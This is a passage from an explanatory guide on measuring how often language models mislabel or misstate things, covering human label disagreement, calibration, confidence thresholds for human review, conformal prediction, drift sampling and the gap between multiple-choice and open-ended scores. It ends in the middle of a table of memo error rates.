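Measuring an error rate requires a right answer, but careful people often disagree about which label to apply. Nakamura, Tan and Yean measured this disagreement in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), using 14 yes/no tasks from published political science. Each researcher labelled 100 texts per task without discussing them, and 13 language models followed the same written instructions.

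Two researchers agreed 98.7% of the time on whether a text contained negative campaigning, but only 53.3% of the time on whether it used emotive rhetoric, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. Their agreement averaged 81% across the 14 tasks.

Raw agreement can be misleading for the same reason as accuracy. If 10% of texts deserve a "yes" and two people each randomly label 10% of texts "yes", they will agree on about 82% of texts, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

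| Tasks | Agreement between people (alpha) | Agreement between models and people (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29–0.44 |

The ranges leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. On the first seven tasks, when two researchers agreed about a text, the models gave the third researcher's answer about 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the two disagreed.

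Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model that disagrees with a human label is not necessarily wrong. That seems right for texts on which people also disagree, but the study doesn't establish that models label as well as experts. The researchers had no training on the tasks and wrote most of the instructions from short descriptions in the original articles. A trained team would probably agree more often and set a higher standard for the models. People and models can also agree on a wrong answer.

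Clearer rules on what to include and how to treat mixed cases raised the researchers' agreement with each other on one task from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the new instructions. Two small, older models did worse, perhaps because the instructions had become too complicated for them.

In other studies, models fell well short of people. In *Universal NER v2* (2026), people marking names in 19 multilingual datasets agreed with each other at an average F1 of 0.741, while the best of three models reached 0.497. The researchers gave the models the same guidelines as the people but did not try to improve the prompts, so better prompts might narrow the gap. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), human coders reading descriptions of rituals agreed almost perfectly on whether a ritual involved singing, yet the models'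 average F1 was only 0.57. It was 0.31 for the two features on which the coders agreed poorly. A model may therefore answer a question badly even when the question is clear enough for people to answer consistently.

Some labels are difficult for both people and models. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), people and models marked errors in translations, and no pair reached an F1 above 0.36 for identifying the type of error. People still agreed with each other more than with the models on most measures. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studied evaluative language and found that agreement between people never exceeded an alpha of 0.38. In that study, the models agreed with the senior researcher more closely than the trainees did on every category.

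The insurer can ask two clerks to assign departments to the same 200 old letters, using only the written definitions. If they disagree on 20, a model can match at most one of them on each of those letters, so its average agreement with the two clerks cannot exceed 95%. The insurer should read the 20 letters before it attributes the missing 5% to the model's errors. If several of them concern renewals, the definitions of "new policies" and "policy changes" probably need revising.

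### Wrong reference answers

Goh and Mueller found many errors in the reference answers of every public dataset of this kind that they examined, and many apparent errors by models turned out to be errors in the reference. One reference answer gives the date of an exam as someone's date of birth. Another classifies Louisiana and Oklahoma as political entities, while a similar record classifies Texas as a location. In a set of leases, the reference answer for an end date is a sentence about French commercial law, so a model that gave the correct date would have scored zero.

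The effect on a measured error rate depends on whether the model and the reference are wrong about the same cases. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of messages and the reference on 3%:

- If they are never wrong about the same message, they disagree on 8%, and the model looks worse than it is.
- If the model gives the same wrong answer wherever the reference is wrong, they disagree on only 2%, and the model looks better than it is.

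The second case is plausible when a letter misleads both clerks and models, or when a model helped to write the reference. Singh and colleagues had people write the reference answers and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check them. They estimated that about 3% of the text records still contained errors. This error rate is too small to explain most of the gap between valid and correct outputs on text, but it is larger than the differences between the leading models, which are often less than a percentage point.

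Reference errors also add up across fields. If each of a record's seven reference values has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 7% of reference records contain an error, and a perfect model would appear to get those records wrong.

The source of the references can also favour one system over another. Zinner compared a newsletter's existing scoring rules with Jev on 169 old news stories, of which the newsletter had marked 59 as important. Each system could select up to 85 stories. The rules selected 50 of the 59 and Jev selected 39, but the labels came from the newsletter's own earlier decisions, so the rules may have had an advantage. The insurer would face a similar problem if it used the department that first received each old letter as the reference, because some of the letters went to the wrong place. The department that eventually dealt with the matter is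 a better reference.

Suppose the insurer tests its model on 400 old messages, and the department the model chooses differs from the reference on 32, or 8%. A senior clerk reads those 32 without knowing which answer came from the model. She decides that the model was wrong on 20 and the reference on 12, which lowers the model's measured error rate to 5%.

That figure is still too low if the model and the reference were both wrong on any of the other 368 messages, where they agree. The clerk reads a random 100 of those and finds that two went to the wrong department. At that rate, about seven of the 368 are wrong, which raises the estimate to 27 errors in 400, or 6.8%. Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be from 5.5% to 11.5%. Reading more of the 368 messages would narrow the range.

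## Deciding which bounded outputs to accept without review

Even if the insurer measures the model's average error rate accurately, it doesn't know which messages the model has sent to the wrong department. If each answer comes with a confidence value, software can accept the answers with the highest values and send the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system settles without a person, and the accepted error rate is the share of those cases it gets wrong.

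Allahyar and colleagues show how the two change together. They applied different thresholds to GLiDE V1.2's answers on the Hugging Face sample.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 90.8% | 13.8% |
| 60% | 82.9% | 10.5% |
| 70% | 76.1% | 8.0% |
| 80% | 67.9% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 56.0% | 2.6% |

A confidence threshold of 90% removes most of the errors but leaves 44% of the cases for people to review. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much reviews and errors cost, and on whether the confidence values match how often the outputs are correct.

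### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy, so that answers given 90% are right nine times in ten. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps:

ECE = sum over all bands of (answers in the band / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

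Suppose 8,000 of the insurer's messages have an average confidence of 99%, and the model gets 99% of them right. The other 2,000 have an average confidence of 90%, but the model gets only 85% right. With these two bands, the ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 percentage point. This is very low, even though confidence is five points too high on the messages where the insurer most needs it to be accurate.

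Allahyar and colleagues give these figures for decision models on the Hugging Face sample:

| Model | ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy | Wrong despite confidence of at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiDE V1.2 | 2.0% | +1.1 points | 0.72% of answers |
| StartLux v1.1 | 2.6% | +2.5 points | 1.28% |
| mammoth-1 | 4.1% | +3.9 points | 1.37% |
| FlexDM | 4.4% | +3.5 points | 0.25% |
| Jeffan-31B | 4.7% | +4.7 points | 1.64% |
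| Jev 1.14 | 8.0% | +7.3 points | 2.65% |

All six models were overconfident, and calibration varied with the subject. GLiDE V1.2's ECE was 1.8% on language tasks but 7.5% on knowledge questions, so the insurer can't assume that a published figure will hold for its mail.

To be useful, confidence values must also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which a low ECE does not guarantee. A model that gives every answer 81.5% confidence and is right 81.5% of the time has an ECE of zero, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence values score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

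Poor calibration is easier to correct than poor ranking. If the insurer finds that answers given with about 95% confidence are right only 88% of the time on old mail, its software can treat 95% as 88%. Adjusting confidence this way can't help when right and wrong answers have the same confidence.

### Sources of confidence

A decision model returns a probability for every option, but an ordinary language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and the provider may not reveal them. Goh and Mueller note that token probabilities were unavailable for Anthropic's models and for some reasoning models from OpenAI and Google. Where they were available, the average token probability detected errors well for some models and badly for others.

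Constrained decoding can make token probabilities misleading. In the burst-pipe example, masking raised the probability of "Home" from 30% to 75% without any new evidence. A developer who wants to use these probabilities should also record them before masking and test which version better predicts errors.

Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence in its answer. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one audit, the systems checked whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system could answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", and had to give its confidence as a percentage.

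On half the cases, AUROC for stated confidence ranged from 0.563 to 0.711, so confidence was somewhat informative but ranked the answers poorly. Accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated, so more accurate systems did not have more useful confidence values. The values were also coarse, and a threshold cannot separate cases with the same value. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different percentages, and Gemini models stated 100% confidence on as many as 73% of cases.

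Software can also ask the model the same question several times and accept an answer only if the runs agree. This works without access to probabilities, but five runs cost about five times as much as one. Agreement shows only that the model is consistent, since a letter that misleads it once may mislead it every time. Chatrath and colleagues point out that several runs on one case are not independent cases, so running 100 letters five times still gives a test set of 100 cases.

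The remaining source is a second model that scores the first model's output. Goh and Mueller's CONSTRUCT method sends the original request, the schema and the finished record to a verifier model in five separate calls, which run at the same time:

1. Some calls ask for one score for the whole record.
2. Others ask for a score for each field.
3. Others ask which fields look wrong, then for a score for the whole record. The software gives 0.1 to each field on that list and 0.9 to the rest.
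4. The software averages the scores for each field.
5. For the record, it combines each set of scores from step 2 into one number and averages the results with the whole-record scores.

Step 5 combines the scores with a harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. In one of Goh and Mueller's examples, an invoice for $1,530.00 is dated 12 February 2024, but the record contains $1,530.50 and 31 February. The final scores were 0.99 for the vendor, 0.03 for the date, 0.16 for the amount and 0.98 for the currency. The ordinary average of these scores is 0.54, but their harmonic mean is only 0.10 because low scores pull it down more.

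Goh and Mueller used GPT-4.1 mini as the verifier and compared CONSTRUCT with token probabilities and simpler LLM judges (language models that assess another model's output). CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC for whole records on all four of their datasets and for all five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A small model can therefore help find a stronger model's errors. Removing any one of the five calls lowered the average AUROC by a relative 3.2–5.7%. The developers ran these tests themselves, and their company uses the method commercially, so the insurer should repeat the comparison on its own records.

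Goh and Mueller warn in a footnote that they designed CONSTRUCT's scores to detect errors rather than to be calibrated probabilities of being right, which is why they call them "trustworthiness scores". In the claim about a customer who slipped on a wet floor, CONSTRUCT gave 0.25 to the field with the invented insured object, but 0.64 to the whole record, which was wrong. An insurer can't read 0.94 as a 94% chance of being right until it has checked how often records with that score are right.

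They also describe companies that review only 1–5% of cases and automate the rest. This cannot work everywhere. On their own benchmark, even the best model made at least one error in 23% of the data-table records, so reviewing 5% would have left errors in at least 18% of all records, however well the scores ranked them.

Confidence can also be one of several conditions for accepting an answer. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model sort notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six diagnostic categories. Their software accepted an answer only if its confidence was high enough, the symptoms in the note supported it, and the language of the note raised no warning.

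On 5,000 notes, accepting every answer gave 71.5% accuracy. The combined rule accepted the answers for 72.3% of the notes, and 84.4% of those were correct. About 62% of the answers it escalated were therefore wrong, compared with about 16% of those it accepted. The rule still accepted roughly 560 wrong answers, which would be far too many for unsupervised diagnosis. Ali and colleagues have not yet tested it with clinicians at work.

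The insurer could similarly require a confident choice of department, a policy number that matches the sender's name, and no contradiction between the department and the answer about complaints.

### The acceptance rule

Once confidence is calibrated, the threshold follows from three quantities. Let r be the cost of reviewing a case, e the cost of an undetected error, and h the share of reviewed cases that still end wrong. For an answer with confidence p:

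- accepting it costs (1 − p) × e on average
- reviewing it costs r + h × e on average.

The insurer should accept when the first cost is no higher than the second:

(1 − p) × e ≤ r + h × e

Dividing by e and rearranging gives

p ≥ 1 − h − r/e

Suppose a review costs $2, a misdirected message costs $50, and 2% of reviewed messages still go to the wrong department. The threshold is 1 − 0.02 − 2/50 = 0.94. At 94%, accepting costs 6% of $50, or $3, and reviewing costs $2 plus 2% of $50, which is also $3.

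Chatrath and colleagues trace the idea to C. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, which concerned systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. With perfect reviewers, h is zero and the threshold becomes 1 − r/e, which is Chow's rule when a right answer carries no penalty. Later research added reviewers who make mistakes and models that learn which cases to pass to reviewers.

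Suppose the insurer has improved its definitions and its model. Each month, 8,000 messages now fall above the threshold, with a 1% error rate, and 2,000 fall below it, with a 15% error rate.

| Policy | Cost of review | Undetected errors | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all 10,000 | $0 | 80 + 300 = 380 | $19,000 | $19,000 |
| Review all 10,000 | $20,000 | 200 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
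| Review only the 2,000 | $4,000 | 80 + 40 = 120 | $6,000 | $10,000 |

Reviewing everything costs the most. It also leaves more errors than reviewing only the 2,000 messages below the threshold, because in this example reviewers are wrong on 2% of messages, while the model is wrong on only 1% of those above the threshold. A real clerk might do better on easy messages and worse on hard ones. If 5% of the 2,000 were still wrong after review, the third policy's total cost would rise to $13,000. Reviewing them would remain worthwhile until that error rate reached 11%.

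The rule applies to the confidence of each answer, so a good average among the accepted answers is not enough. GLiDE V1.2 was right on 95.0% of the answers with a confidence of at least 80%, which is above the insurer's 94%, but the more confident answers raised that average. The first table implies that it was right on only about 84% of the answers with a confidence between 80% and 90%. At the insurer's costs, accepting one of these would cost about $8, compared with $3 for a review.

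Overconfidence has a similar effect. If Jev's average gap of 7.3 points applied to answers given with 94% confidence, only about 87% of them would be right. Accepting one would cost about $6.65 on average, more than twice the cost of reviewing it.

Each output also needs its own threshold, because errors differ in cost. The threshold is 58% if a wrong answer about complaints costs $5, and 97% if a wrong currency costs $200. While h is 2%, the threshold cannot exceed 98%, whatever an error costs, because the reviewer would be wrong more often than a model with a higher chance of being right.

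For a yes/no question, one kind of error may be much more serious than the other. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, describe a system with two thresholds. Software answers "no" when the probability of "yes" is below the lower threshold, answers "yes" when it is at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person.

Suppose missing an injury costs the insurer $2,000, wrongly recording one costs $20, and a review costs $2. Assume for simplicity, as Muric and Minton do, that reviewers are always right. If s is the probability that a letter reports an injury, accepting "no" costs an average of $2,000 × s, which is less than a review only when s is under 0.1%. Accepting "yes" costs an average of $20 × (1 − s), which is less than a review only when s is above 90%. A letter with a 5% chance of reporting an injury therefore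 goes to a person, even though "no" has a confidence of 95%.

The insurer may have too few clerks to review every case the rule sends them. Muric and Minton treat this as a fixed review budget. For a yes/no question where both errors matter equally, they show that it is best to review the cases with probabilities closest to 50%, where an error is most likely. When one error costs more than the other, the insurer should first review the cases where review is expected to save the most money. Both conclusions assume perfectly calibrated probabilities, and Muric and Minton tested their framework on simulated probabilities instead of real cases.

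### Testing the threshold on labelled cases

The insurer should choose its threshold on one set of labelled messages and test it on another. A threshold may look best on one set partly because that set happens to contain few confident errors. Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds on 375 cases and tested them on the other 375. When they required each arrangement to beat its target by five percentage points on the first set, 95% passed on the second, compared with 46% without that margin.

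The number of messages in the test determines how low an error rate it can establish. Suppose the true error rate among accepted messages is q. The probability that n randomly chosen messages contain no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1% and n = 300, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

If a clerk finds no errors in 300 random accepted messages, the insurer can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of messages checked. To show that the rate is at most 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,000 messages without an error, which would cost $6,000 to check at $2 each.

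A system with a true error rate of 1% will usually fail the test with 300 messages, because a sample of that size will contain three errors on average. Three errors in 300 give an upper limit on the error rate of about 2.6%, and ten in 1,000 give about 1.7%. These limits come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the highest error rate at which so few errors would occur 5% of the time. The insurer has to decide before the test what limit it needs, then check enough messages to have a reasonable chance of meeting it.

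The calculation assumes that the messages are independent. Twenty letters from one family about one burst pipe may all cause the same mistake, so they provide less evidence than 20 unrelated letters. Chatrath and colleagues recommend treating such groups as units when calculating the limits. The insurer could sample at most one message from each claim.

The injury question is the hardest to test. Its threshold is 0.1%, so one in 1,000 letters just below it reports an injury. The insurer can't confirm a rate that low with a few hundred letters, and most organisations won't have thousands of labelled letters near the threshold. It may be more sensible to have code search for words such as "hospital" and send every match to a person, whatever the model's confidence.

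### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction is a method that returns a set of answers instead of one. It guarantees that the set will contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%, even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. With 999 labelled messages, the insurer could apply it as follows:

1. For each message, subtract the probability the model gave to the right department from 1. A high score means the model did badly.
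2. Sort the 999 scores and take the 950th smallest, since 95% of (999 + 1) is 950. Suppose it is 0.92.
3. For each new message, keep every department whose own score is at most 0.92, which means a probability of at least 8%.

If the model gives a new message 93% for motor claims and 5% for complaints, the set contains only motor claims, and the software accepts that choice. If it gives another message 60% for policy changes and 30% for billing, both departments stay in the set, and a clerk chooses. A message with an empty set also goes to a clerk.

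The guarantee is an average over all messages, so it does not directly limit the error rate among accepted messages. At 95%, the sets may omit the right department for 500 of 10,000 messages. If the software accepts 8,000 messages and all 500 failures are among them, 6.25% of the accepted messages are wrong. The insurer still has to test the accepted messages separately.

The average can also be high when the sets always miss a rare answer. If 100 of a month's 10,000 letters report an injury, the sets could omit "yes" for all 100 and still contain the right answer for 99% of the mail. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) measured this in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, using 15 datasets on topics such as fraud, disease and equipment failure, with sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time.

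| Method | Rare cases with the right answer in the set, average | Failures of a truck's air-pressure system |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all answers | 30.5% | 0.8% |
| A separate threshold for each answer | 92.2% | 89.8% |

The truck failures made up 1.7% of the dataset in Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal's study. The figures in the last column come from one family of conventional classifiers tested on tables of data, so the percentages may differ for language models reading letters. With either kind of model, the failure occurs because common cases make up nearly all the labelled examples and therefore determine a shared threshold.

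To set a separate threshold for "yes" on injuries, the insurer repeats the three steps using only letters that report an injury. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 such letters, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99. If one letter in 100 reports an injury, the insurer would have to label about 9,900 letters, nearly a month's mail, to find 99. Searching old injury claims would be faster but would miss letters whose injuries nobody noticed at the time, which are probably the hardest ones. A separate threshold also leaves more letters with both "yes" and "no" in the set, which gives the clerks more work.

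### Testing the model and its reviewers together

Chatrath and colleagues, who work at the AI data company Scale AI, call their framework READY. Its main idea is to set a target for the final result, after any human review, and find the cheapest threshold that meets it. If c is coverage, a is accuracy among accepted cases and b is accuracy among reviewed cases, the reliability of the whole system is

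c × a + (1 − c) × b

For the insurer, that is 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.98 = 98.8%, which matches the 120 errors in 10,000 messages.

On the patient records, Chatrath and colleagues set a target of 76%. They assumed that reviewers would get 90% of escalated cases right. A system passed only if the lower limit of its estimated reliability, calculated with 95% confidence, reached the target. These are four of the 16 results:

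| System | Accuracy without review | Cases reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the difference to Sonnet's better ranking (AUROC 0.681 versus 0.601). GLM-5.2 needed the least review and its estimate exceeded the target, but the evidence was too weak for it to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only because people reviewed every case, since none of the thresholds allowed by its five confidence values was good enough.

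However, the amount of review needed at a single target is a rough measure. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the best AUROC but needed review of 61.9% of its outputs, while MiniMax M3, with the same accuracy and a lower AUROC, needed 33.9%. Qwen's nearest available threshold gave much higher reliability than the target required. Comparing systems at several targets would reduce this effect.

The assumed 90% accuracy for reviewers is the weakest part of the results, because nobody reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that these cases may be harder than average, so reviewers may be less accurate on them than on ordinary cases. They calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still pass, which was 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna would therefore fail if reviewers did slightly worse than assumed.

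The 76% target was also low. The reported figures imply that about 16% of the answers accepted from Claude Sonnet 5 were wrong, and about 22% of those from GPT-5.4. Meeting that target does not justify a hospital using either system unsupervised. The method is more useful to the insurer than the results, because the insurer can set its own target and replace the assumption about reviewers with a measurement, by having a second clerk check a sample of the escalated messages after review.

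### Sampling accepted messages after launch

A threshold that passed its test can stop working when the mail changes. Suppose the insurer starts selling pet insurance in May but does not add a department for it to the model's list. A customer writes that her dog has broken a leg, and the model returns "home claims" with 97% confidence. The software accepts this answer without review. Because the clerks see only escalated messages, their records may show no increase in errors.

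This kind of change, called drift, also invalidates conformal guarantees, which assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. To detect drift, the insurer has to keep checking a random sample of the messages it accepts.

Checking a sample of 300 messages a month costs $600 at $2 each. If the true error rate is 1%, the clerk finds three errors on average. The insurer could investigate whenever she finds seven or more. That would cause a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the error rate rose to 3%, the insurer would have about an 80% chance of catching the rise each month. The rise would add 160 errors a month among the 8,000 accepted messages, at a cost of $8,000, so the sample would pay for itself if it helped the insurer fix the problem even a few days sooner.

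A random sample of 300 contains only about three letters that report an injury, or fewer if the software has already escalated most of them. The insurer therefore needs an extra sample to find rare and costly errors, for example one drawn from accepted letters that mention pain, a doctor or an ambulance. It should keep these results separate from those of the random sample, because an error rate from selected letters does not apply to all the mail.

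Some changes need more than a monthly sample. Under READY, the required response depends on what has changed:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The costs or the target | Recalculate the threshold from the existing results |
| The definition of a right answer | Mark the stored outputs again, if they contain enough information |
| The model, its instructions or the kind of mail | Run the model again and repeat the test |

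If the cost of a review rises from $2 to $3, for example, the insurer can lower its threshold from 94% to 92% without running the model again, but it still has to test the new threshold. If the provider replaces the model, even with a more accurate one, the insurer has to retest the old threshold before relying on it, because a score of 94% from the new model may correspond to a different error rate. Each test of a revised threshold also needs messages that played no part in choosing it, so an insurer that adjusts the threshold after a failed test must label new messages for the next test.

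## How often open-ended answers are wrong

The insurer can test its choice of department because each message has a right one. Its 10,000 draft replies a month have no set of correct answers to check against, and an error rate measured on choices may not predict well how often the replies are wrong. Several research groups have asked models the same questions with and without a list of options to see how much the form of the answer matters.

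### The same questions with and without options

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search on factual questions about the day's BBC News reports, in six languages. On 6 April 2026, they asked that day's questions both with five answer options and without any, so that the chatbots had to write their own answers. Three language models from different companies compared the written answers with the reference answers, accepting paraphrases and close rounding but marking replies such as "I could not find" as wrong.

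Across 850 pairs of answers, the chatbots chose the correct option 86.9% of the time but wrote a correct answer only 70.2–71.1% of the time, depending on the grader. The gap was about 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, 13 for Grok 4, 15 for GPT-5 and 21 for GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the six chatbots.

All three graders gave the same verdict on 94.7% of the answers and ranked the chatbots in the same order, so one unusually harsh grader cannot explain the gap. But all three could be making the same mistakes, and the researchers had not yet compared the graders' verdicts with a person's.

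Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested more of the possible explanations in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. They used 670 calculation problems from atmospheric science. A model either picked one of four answers or, in the open-ended form, wrote a program that calculated the answer. Software compared the program's result with the reference answer, so no language model did any grading. The researchers ran three models in both forms and used published multiple-choice scores for three others.

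Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% without. Across the six models, the gap was 30–45 points. Ran and colleagues then checked how much of it had other causes:

| Possible cause | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict marking | Accept answers within 20% of the reference instead of 5% | Accuracy without options rose by 2–3 points |
| Lucky guesses | Correct the scores for chance | Accuracy with options fell by 2–14 points |
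| Faulty answer keys | Remove 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems | Accuracy rose by 6–18 points without options and 2–6 with them |

After all three adjustments, the models still scored 12–27 points higher when given answer options. Writing a program adds difficulty, but it probably explains little of the gap for strong models. On a separate set of problems, each strong model's score differed by no more than about 3 points between writing a program and answering directly.

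The gap is also large in medicine. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, removed the options from 2,576 medical exam questions, and the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The drop ranged from about 24 to 40 points and was largest for the two models with specialist medical training. Another language model graded the written answers, and an expert who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49. However, some exam questions make little sense without their options. "Which of these is a risk factor?" may have a dozen correct answers, but the key contains only one, so part of the drop may be due to the questions rather than the models.

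### Why options raise scores

Guessing is the easiest cause to correct for. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random from m options for the rest. Its score is

s = k + (1 − k)/m

which gives

k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Correcting for guessing among four options lowers GPT-5.5's score on the atmospheric problems from 80.1% to 73.5%. The same correction lowers the score on the news questions, which have five options, from 86.9% to 83.6%, leaving a gap of about 13 points.

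The ordinary correction for chance is too small if the model can eliminate options. If GPT-5.5 could always rule out two of the four before guessing, m would be 2 and k would be 60.2%, only about 7 points above the 53.0% of problems on which it calculated an answer within 20% of the reference. Nobody knows how often it ruled options out, but elimination could account for much of the gap that remains after the correction.

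Options can even reveal the answer without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions with four options, and 41% on a harder version with ten, where chance is 10%. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), three models saw only the options of 400 Ukrainian legal questions that had already passed a filter against such shortcuts. With one version of the prompt, two of them scored close to chance, but the third was right 49% of the time. These experiments show that shortcuts exist, but not how often a model uses them when it can also see the question.

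A model can also work back from the options. Ran and colleagues looked at problems that models had miscalculated. When given options, the same model often reached the same wrong value and then picked the nearest option, sometimes after writing that its own result was not listed. On problems with several parts, choosing the right letter could earn full credit even when the model's program got one part wrong.

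One news question asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia. GPT-5 calculated about 6,050 per 100,000 people, ruled out an option of 355,678 per 100,000 as impossible, and correctly chose 6,240. Without the answer options, it might have written 6,050, which some graders would reject.

Grading errors can widen or narrow the gap. A grader may reject a correct written answer because of its wording, and Suzgun and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of 2–3 points from disagreements between graders. A model can also reason correctly but select the wrong option. GPT-5 explained that India's foreign intelligence service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, which would have been right as a written answer, but then returned the letter for the Ministry of External Affairs.

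Models are sometimes right more often when they write an answer than when they choose one from a list. Rahmani and colleagues found this with six older models, most of them small, on short questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions. The reason may be that a list places the misconception in front of the model.

### What follows for choosing a model

A supplier that reports 95% on a multiple-choice professional exam has shown that its model can usually recognise the right answer among options somebody else has written. The exam doesn't test whether the model can write a correct reply to a customer's letter, which is what the insurer needs it to do.

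The insurer also can't subtract a standard amount from the exam score, since the drop ranged from about 11 to 45 points in these studies. The models' ranking may change too. On the atmospheric problems, DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 88.1% to GPT-5.5's 80.1% with options, but 43.3% to 49.6% without them. Rankings also changed in Chandak and colleagues' study, but not in the news study. In the medical study, larger models led smaller ones from the same company by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without, so a multiple-choice test could understate how far a cheap model trails an expensive one at writing answers.

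Giving a model fixed options may also hide a weakness in admitting uncertainty in its own words. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested two models on questions about video, sound and text. When all three inputs were corrupted, the models were right 57–72% of the time if declining to answer was one of the options, but only 8–22% of the time if they had to decline in their own words. An insurer whose model reliably picks "not enough information" when choosing a department should therefore check separately whether the letters the model writes ask for missing facts.

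For bounded outputs, giving the model options can help in live use as well as in tests. For example, a list of the amounts in a letter helps the model process live mail just as it would in a test. The insurer can keep such fields as choices and test its own letters as open-ended text.

### Error rates of long answers

Models now answer short factual questions well. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), 14 models each answered 70 such questions. One language model judged 95.5% of the 980 answers correct and another 96.6%, and a manual check of 50 gave similar results. Each answer received a single verdict as a whole. The researchers also asked for explanations and advice but did not score their correctness in this way, because such responses have no single right answer. Most of the insurer's letters resemble these explanations and advice more than the short factual answers.

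Evaluators usually split longer answers into claims, such as one date or one amount, and check each. AIgazine reports on an OpenAI test with prompts that resemble ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access found that 0.8% of claims by GPT-5.2 Thinking were wrong and that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Neither figure counts omissions.

A model's error rate can change sharply from test to test. AIgazine reports that GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of responses. In an OpenAI chart based on real ChatGPT conversations with browsing, those rates are 4.5% and 4.8%. The rate for claims is about four times as high there, but the rate for responses is about a third lower. The tests may have differed in their conversations, their graders or how they defined a claim.

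A newer model can also improve much more per claim than per response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each response. An insurer sends whole letters, so the per-response figure is more relevant to it.

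The measured error rate also depends on the judge. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) checked whether the videos cited in AI search answers supported the answers' claims. Two language models classified roughly 4–6% of claims as unsupported, depending on the subject, while GPT-5.2 classified 12–19% as unsupported, mostly for overstating what the video said. If a draft told a customer that her floor "is covered" when the policy says it "may be covered after inspection", one judge would mark an error and another would accept the draft.

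### Reports written from supplied documents

A reply about a claim is like a report written from a file of documents, because the model should take its facts from the letter, the policy and the claim record. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured errors in this kind of writing. They gave four AI systems the official filings of 30 companies for 12 quarters and had each write a 900–1,200-word memo for every company and quarter. A program then split the 1,440 memos into 77,272 statements and compared each with the same filings.

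| | Codex (GPT-5.5) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the filings contradict | 1.77% | 1.28% | 1.17% | 1.19% |
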